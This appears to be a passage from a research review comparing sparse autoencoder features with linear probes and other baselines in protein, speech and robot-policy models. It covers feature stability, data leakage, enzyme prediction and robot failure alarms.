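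Named features were more stable. In two OpenVLA dictionaries, 81 to 83 per cent of the features that Ahmed and colleagues had named appeared in both, and 73 per cent had the same name. On the physical robot, a second run recovered 86 to 100 per cent of the features whose names had held. Requiring high precision for a name probably selects stable features, so these figures do not apply to the rest of the dictionary. The number of named concepts can also vary between runs even if most names are stable. For the bell task, two runs on LingBot-VLA produced 11 and 19 named concepts about upcoming movements.

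No protein study appears to report how many features recur when an SAE is retrained. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer, but each had different settings, so they were not repeats. Their L1 penalty may make features more likely to recur, because 81 per cent of features were stable with this design in GPT-2, compared with 52 per cent for TopK, although the L1 design had worse reconstruction. Measuring recurrence in a protein model would take only a few more training runs on the same activations, with no new biological labels.

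Two repeat training runs can show that a dictionary is very unstable, but they are too few to establish that a particular feature is reliable. A feature that recurs in half of all runs has a 25 per cent chance of appearing in both.

### Features shared by different models

A feature found in two separately trained networks is more likely to reflect the data or the task than a peculiarity of one network. To look for shared features, researchers can run both networks on the same inputs and compare when their features are active. They can't use the cosine similarity between feature directions, because the coordinates of one network have no fixed relation to those of another.

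HuBERT and Whisper shared between 50 and 180 features by this test. Two SAEs trained on the same network would also differ somewhat, so the overlap should be compared with that between two training runs. At layer 12, HuBERT's SAE shared 180 features with Whisper's and 3,164 with a second SAE trained on HuBERT, a ratio of about 6 per cent. At layer 1, the ratio was 12 per cent. Aparin and colleagues attribute the small overlap to differences in training data and objective, which is plausible. But the test would also miss shared information that the two dictionaries divide differently, for example if only one splits a vowel into several features. Predicting each HuBERT feature from several Whisper features would allow for this.

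Text models can look much more alike. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated the activations of several language models into a shared space and trained one SAE there. For each of 590 candidate features, it compared the inputs that activated the feature most strongly in different models, and the typical overlap was 0.57 on the same scale as IoU. This test is much easier to pass than a match between two independently trained SAEs, because it uses a single SAE in a space built to be shared.

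For protein models, Parsan and colleagues compared how well features from the small and large versions of ESM-2 matched database labels. The larger version's best feature had a higher F1 for more than 400 of the 476 labels. This does not show that the two models share features, because features that activate differently can match the same label. Comparing the features by IoU would be straightforward, because both models produce one activation for each residue of the same protein.

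Robot studies have compared feature names and summary statistics across policies, but apparently not the features themselves. A name based on a feature's activity in one policy is also not a reliable guide to steering another. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped motion features in OpenVLA, the arm usually moved as the name described. In π0.5, it moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping a feature named for movement towards +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent, while clamping random features gave 48 per cent. They traced the reversal to π0.5 itself, where directions that predict a movement, including those from classifiers trained with labels, point away from the change in activation that would cause it.

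### Relatives, speakers and scenes

Researchers usually test feature names on held-out data, but this data can be almost identical to data they already used. The network may also have trained on a recording that was held out from both SAE training and the naming procedure.

In protein data, leakage comes mainly from common ancestry. Suppose a family has five closely related members and a researcher randomly splits all proteins into two halves. The chance that a given member has at least one relative in the other half is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. For larger families, it is close to certainty. A feature name can then pass the test just because both halves contain nearly the same sequences.

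Setlur and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping Swiss-Prot proteins that shared at least 30 per cent of their residues over most of their length, then drawing at most one protein from each group. This removes close relatives, though distant ones can still share a fold and a function. To claim that a feature marks a function in general, researchers need a stricter split that keeps whole families out of the data used to name features. Even that split would not show how ESM-2 represents families absent from its training data, because the model was trained on tens of millions of sequences. Testing this would require proteins without close relatives in that training data.

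In speech data, the same person can appear in both the training and test halves. The vowel-removal test used only five speakers, so a classifier could learn how those five people pronounce the letter A. Training on four speakers and testing on the fifth, repeated so that each speaker is held out once, would prevent this. Holding out whole collections of recordings would likewise prevent a classifier from relying on particular microphones or background noise.

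Robot data is repetitive at several levels. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so splitting frames at random puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Ahmed and colleagues trained their LIBERO dictionaries on even-numbered frames and chose feature names using odd-numbered frames from the same episodes, so their later test on separate episodes was essential. For OpenVLA, they held out one of ten tasks when training the SAE and choosing names, but the policy had trained on all ten, and the held-out task took place in a familiar scene.

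A better split would hold out every task in a scene, which is possible with LIBERO's roughly 20 scenes. To test the policy's own generality as well, researchers would need scenes it was not trained on. Swann and colleagues' four measures cannot replace such a test because they cover only the policy's training demonstrations.

### Controls run and missing

In the table, "missing" means that no published study appears to report the test.

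| Control | Proteins | Speech | Robot policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Simon and Zou: database labels only | missing | Ahmed and colleagues: SAE on OpenVLA only |
| Naming rule applied to random directions | missing; neurons only | missing; neurons only | Ahmed and colleagues: three policies |
| Shuffled labels | Setlur and colleagues | missing for phonemes | Ahmed and colleagues |
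| Partly random SAE | missing | missing | missing |
| Second training run | missing | Aparin and colleagues: HuBERT | Ahmed and colleagues: named features; Jin and colleagues: top features; Swann and colleagues: by eye |
| Matching features between models | missing; Parsan and colleagues compare labels | Aparin and colleagues: HuBERT and Whisper | missing; names and statistics only |
| Data split by group | Setlur and colleagues: no close relatives; whole families missing | new speakers missing | Ahmed and colleagues: new starting positions and one new task; new scenes missing |

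Filling most of the gaps for proteins and speech would need only computing time, because the sequences, recordings and labels already exist. New scenes for robots take more work, because someone has to build them and run the policy in them. Until then, researchers could at least hold out whole scenes from the existing simulations when they train the SAE and name its features.

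## Using the features, compared with simpler tools

A reliably named feature may still be of little practical use if a simpler tool does the same job. Researchers usually compare SAE features with a linear probe, which they train directly on the activations using labels. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. At best, they make that information easier to understand or easier to use, for instance when labelled examples are scarce.

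### Doubts from text models

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the language model Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

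They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. Including them brought no average gain when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes were no better when some training labels were wrong, and often worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

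A feature for the phrase "living room" illustrates the last problem. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts. The AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature did not respond to the phrase in French translations, and its AUROC fell to 0.64.

The result also depends on how much effort goes into the baseline. When SAE probes could use every token but the baselines could use only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. Once the baselines could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared when the researchers found a strong baseline.

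Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Linear probes were almost perfect even on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data, and about 20 features together fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The group then gave SAE research a lower priority, though it did not call SAEs useless.

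Later work has not closed the gap between SAEs and linear probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features, which linear probes detected with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A newer design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) was only marginally better than earlier SAEs on the 113 datasets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar data when a network has more features than coordinates, and argues for better sparse codes. This is a reason to keep working on SAEs, but it does not show that current ones are better than probes.

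Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Position*. They accept that SAEs may be worse for detecting or steering a concept the researcher has already chosen, but argue that SAEs are especially good for finding concepts the researcher could not have specified, such as the qualities of a news headline that predict clicks. An SAE produces a list of features to search, so the researcher does not need to start with a label, as they would with a probe.

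This distinction fits most of the results, but discoveries made with SAEs also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through SAE features that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human-written ones in a space. They later found that an ordinary probe trained on the same dataset also responded most strongly to punctuation. Smith and colleagues used features to find misleading formatting differences in their own data, and thought they could plausibly have found them without an SAE, given more time. In these cases, the SAE may mainly have saved time.

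### What a tie can be worth

SAE features can be preferable to raw activations even when classifiers trained on each are equally accurate, because they make decisions easier to explain. A linear classifier adds up one term for each input. Single coordinates of an activation seldom have a clear meaning, so their terms explain little, whereas the terms for named features show which features led to the decision. For example, a biologist who learns that a protein was classified as an enzyme because of features for a certain catalytic site can look for that site in the sequence.

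This advantage depends on the names being accurate and on a few terms making up most of the score. Researchers can also get named terms more simply, by training one linear probe per concept and using the probes' outputs as the inputs to a final classifier. An SAE is worth the extra trouble if it provides concepts that nobody had thought to label, or if it needs fewer labels.

### Predicting what an enzyme does

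Hu and colleagues used the SAE features of ESM-C to predict Enzyme Commission numbers, which classify enzymes by the reactions they speed up. Their data contained 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes in 161 subclasses. They averaged each feature over the protein and trained a logistic regression classifier on 80 per cent of the proteins. One version used only the list of each protein's 64 strongest features, another used the strengths of all features, and a third used both.

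They compared these with two methods that work directly on the sequence. BLASTp, the standard program for finding related proteins, assigns each protein the subclass of its closest relatives in the training set. The other method is a classifier whose only input is which triplets of neighbouring amino acids occur in the protein.

| Method | Right subclass ranked first | Right subclass in top five |
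|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid triplets | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE, list of strongest features | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE, feature strengths | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| SAE, both | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no relative for 123 of the 974 test proteins, and these count as errors. For the rest, its first answer was right 92 per cent of the time. For the 123 proteins without a relative, the list of strongest features put the right subclass in the top five 62 per cent of the time. Using BLASTp where it finds a relative and this list elsewhere would give a top-five accuracy of 90.5 per cent, the same as the best SAE classifier. The features are therefore most useful as a supplement to BLASTp.

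The study has no baseline that uses ESM-C's dense activations, so it cannot show whether the SAE adds anything to the protein model. The random split can also put close relatives in both the training and test sets. In a stricter test, Hu and colleagues held out one whole subclass at a time and predicted which of the seven top-level classes it belonged to. Predictions from SAE features were right 47.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.6 per cent for triplets. Hu and colleagues put chance at one in seven (14.3 per cent), but always choosing the most common class would be right for about 23 per cent of the whole dataset.

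Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It groups proteins by their similarity to the training set and gives top-five accuracy for each group. Weighted by the stated group sizes, the results for the list of strongest features average about 70 per cent, not 88.5.

The explanations are only partial. The most informative feature for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, is fittingly described as the geometry of a catalytic site common in that class. But its mutual information with the class is 0.025, meaning that knowing the feature's value removes less than 5 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a protein is a hydrolase, so the classifier must combine many features. The paper also lists 169,859 uncharacterised groups of proteins that may be enzymes, but Hu and colleagues found these by searching for keywords in database entries, not by using SAE features.

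### Learning from a few measurements

Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, compared sparse autoencoder features with dense activations, which the enzyme study did not do. They predicted the fitness of mutated proteins, meaning how well each performed in a laboratory test (for example, how brightly a fluorescent protein glowed). Laboratories can often measure only a few dozen variants, and a more convenient representation should help most when there are so few measurements.

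They used six sets of measurements on five proteins. For each set, they adapted the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 to the protein's relatives and trained an SAE with 4,096 features. They then fitted the same type of linear model to the SAE features, to the dense activations and to ESM-2's output scores. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured fitness for randomly chosen variants, averaged over the six sets.

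| Measurements used for training | SAE features | Dense activations | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

SAE features have only a small advantage over dense activations. With 24 measurements, two thirds of that advantage comes from the fluorescent protein, where SAE features scored 0.38 and dense activations 0.26. ESM-2's output scores did better than both, at 0.43. For the other datasets, the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Across all the tests, including harder ones with mutations at new positions, SAE features did better in 58 per cent of cases. These results are weak evidence that sparse features help when data is scarce.

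Tsui and colleagues also designed variants by strengthening the most predictive features. For one protein, an earlier experiment had measured nearly every combination of amino acids at four positions, so they could look up the measured fitness of their designs, which is close to a laboratory test of steering. The 50 SAE designs had an average fitness of 0.67, compared with 0.08 for designs based on dense activations and 0.33 for random mutations. The best SAE design scored 3.89, close to the best random one at 3.61. The designs based on dense activations came from a different search procedure, which may partly explain their low average.

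### Finding missing protein labels

If a feature matches a label almost everywhere but also activates strongly on a protein without that label, the protein database may be missing a label. Simon and Zou found a feature that marks one conserved residue in the Nudix motif and was strongly active on a protein with no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The surrounding region closely resembled the labelled motifs, and InterPro does list a Nudix motif in that protein. Another feature, which covers about 80 residues, suggested a missing label for peptidase S1, a type of protein-cutting domain, and InterPro confirmed this too.

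These cases show that features can find gaps in one database, but the missing biology was already recorded in another, InterPro, and searching it directly would have been simpler. Simon and Zou do not report how many such mismatches they checked or how many were missing labels, so the examples do not show how reliable the method is. A linear probe for the Nudix motif might also flag the unlabelled protein, just as a probe helped Kantamneni and colleagues find wrongly labelled sentences in a grammar dataset.

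A third example goes further but has less support. One feature activates next to the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activate it have no labels for these sites. Simon and Zou used the labels on one protein to propose binding sites in others, and say that the proposals still need validation. A laboratory could mutate the proposed residues and measure whether binding weakens. If binding weakened, the feature would have helped people find new binding sites, regardless of how well it performs as a classifier.

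### Detecting hallucinations in Whisper

Besides steering Whisper away from hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict them from the encoder. They trained logistic regression at each encoder layer on recordings without speech, using either the original activations or the SAE features. Averaged over the layers, the AUROC on the full test set was 0.76 with activations and 0.74 with features for Whisper-small, and 0.77 with activations and 0.80 with features for Whisper large-v3.

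The results are nearly tied, and the small differences may come from how the group averaged frames rather than from sparsity. The group averaged the original activations over all frames, but averaged each feature only over the frames where it was active, which preserves short sounds better. The comparison would be fairer if the activation-based classifier had a better way of combining frames.

Performance levelled off at 50 to 100 features, out of 6,144 or 10,240. That is few enough to inspect, but the study does not name the features, so the classifier's decisions remain unexplained. The labels also come from Whisper's own confidence scores, which anyone who has run the whole model can read directly. The classifier's practical advantage is that it works before Whisper writes any text, but the activation-based classifier and a separate speech-detection program do too.

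### A failure alarm for robots

Ahmed and colleagues make the most direct use of feature names. Their MIND method monitors named features while a robot works and raises an alarm when the features' activity resembles that of a failing attempt. It records whether each feature is on, how often it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A classifier combines these numbers into a score, and the alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

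The table compares this alarm with one that uses the full activation and its running averages. False alarms are shares of successful attempts.

| Policy and task | AUROC, activation | AUROC, named features | False alarms, activation | False alarms, named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
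| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% | 2% |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% | 3% |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

For π0.5 in simulation, the AUROCs are tied. Named features gave half as many false alarms, but that is only about three instead of five in 88 successful attempts. They also caught 99 per cent of the 77 failures, compared with 95 per cent, and typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. A much simpler rule, which raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful ones, took 158 steps.

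On the real robot, the uncertainty ranges for both alarms include chance. A variant that averages three scores reached 0.84 on the pot-and-lid task, but it was the best of several. Ahmed and colleagues think the results were weak because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, leaving little of each failure to detect.

### Splitting the score into named parts

In its basic form, MIND's score is linear. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the recorded numbers, w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, and a bar the average over frames of successful attempts. Then

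s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

Suppose the feature "the gripper closes next" has a weight of 2 and has been on in 90 per cent of recent frames instead of the usual 30. It adds 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.2 to the score. If "the bowl is grasped" has a weight of −3 and has been on in none of those frames instead of the usual 50 per cent, it adds −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5. MIND adds up the terms for features with the same name and lists the largest totals. In this example, these totals would suggest that the policy is closing the gripper without having grasped the bowl.

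The split accounts exactly for the alarm's score, but it does not explain the policy's behaviour. It does not apply to the result with an AUROC of 0.991, which Ahmed and colleagues obtained with a tree-based classifier for π0.5 in simulation. Some of the parts are also uninformative. In one OpenVLA failure, the largest contribution, 32 per cent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30 per cent.

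Linear probes could provide names too. On the real robot, probes found every concept on MIND's list, with a median AUROC above 0.99 in the backbone for both tasks. The SAE's named features in the backbone covered only some of those concepts. Ahmed and colleagues did not test an alarm built from one probe per concept. Comparing MIND with such an alarm would be the most informative comparison, because MIND already needs labels for all its concepts to name the features.

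Labels also helped with steering. For all fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA, directions fitted with labels moved the arm the intended way in 95 to 100 per cent of steps. Single SAE features reached only 54 and 68 per cent for two of those concepts.

### How good the explanations are

A language model turns MIND's record of each attempt into a short note. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the notes agree with the record and whether they identify the real failure. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record, and it labelled 11 of 12 successful attempts normal. On π0.5 in simulation, 75 per cent of the answers matched. The language model usually reports the record accurately, but the record itself may be wrong or incomplete.

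The notes were much worse at identifying what had gone wrong. Checked against the simulator, they gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of π0.5 failures. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well, with 16 of 48 for OpenVLA and 36 per cent for π0.5. On OpenVLA, the language model was given the rule's answer and kept it in 41 of the 48 cases, so the two results are not independent.

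On the real robot, the labels were good enough to judge 8 of the 11 failures with the pot and lid. The notes were right for 3 of these 8 when the record contained only the best feature for each concept, and for 1 when the record contained all the features. They often confused a lid that the robot never grasped with one it failed to place, because features for holding the lid were briefly active even when the hand was empty. For the cups, the notes were right for 4 of 10 failures, but described only one or two of the 8 successes as normal. The notes can help a reader decide where to look in a recording, but they don't yet diagnose failures reliably.

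### Prediction, discovery and mechanism

Papers make different claims about features: that they predict well, that they help people find something, or that they describe how the model computes. Evidence for one claim is often treated as evidence for the others. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a claim about a mechanism needs evidence that the unmodified model uses the proposed variables. Good prediction does not provide this, because a classifier can use information that the model ignores. For example, Hu and colleagues say that their features show why a protein gets its predicted class, but the features only explain the added classifier's choice, not what ESM-C does with them when it predicts amino acids.

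Even a successful intervention can mislead, as shown by a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues that the survey describes. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second affects the output, but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher takes the activation (−1, 0) and changes its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) to match that of (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. This makes the diagonal direction appear to carry the concept, although the network never uses the second coordinate to carry it in normal use.

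Researchers could test whether MIND's explanation gives the mechanism behind failures by intervening in attempts that are about to fail. They would change only the features that the explanation identifies as the cause, keep the new values within their normal range, and check whether the robot succeeds more often than after equally large changes to other features. They could repeat the test with directions from linear probes for the same concepts. If the probes worked equally well, the explanation might still be right, but researchers would not have needed the SAE to find it.
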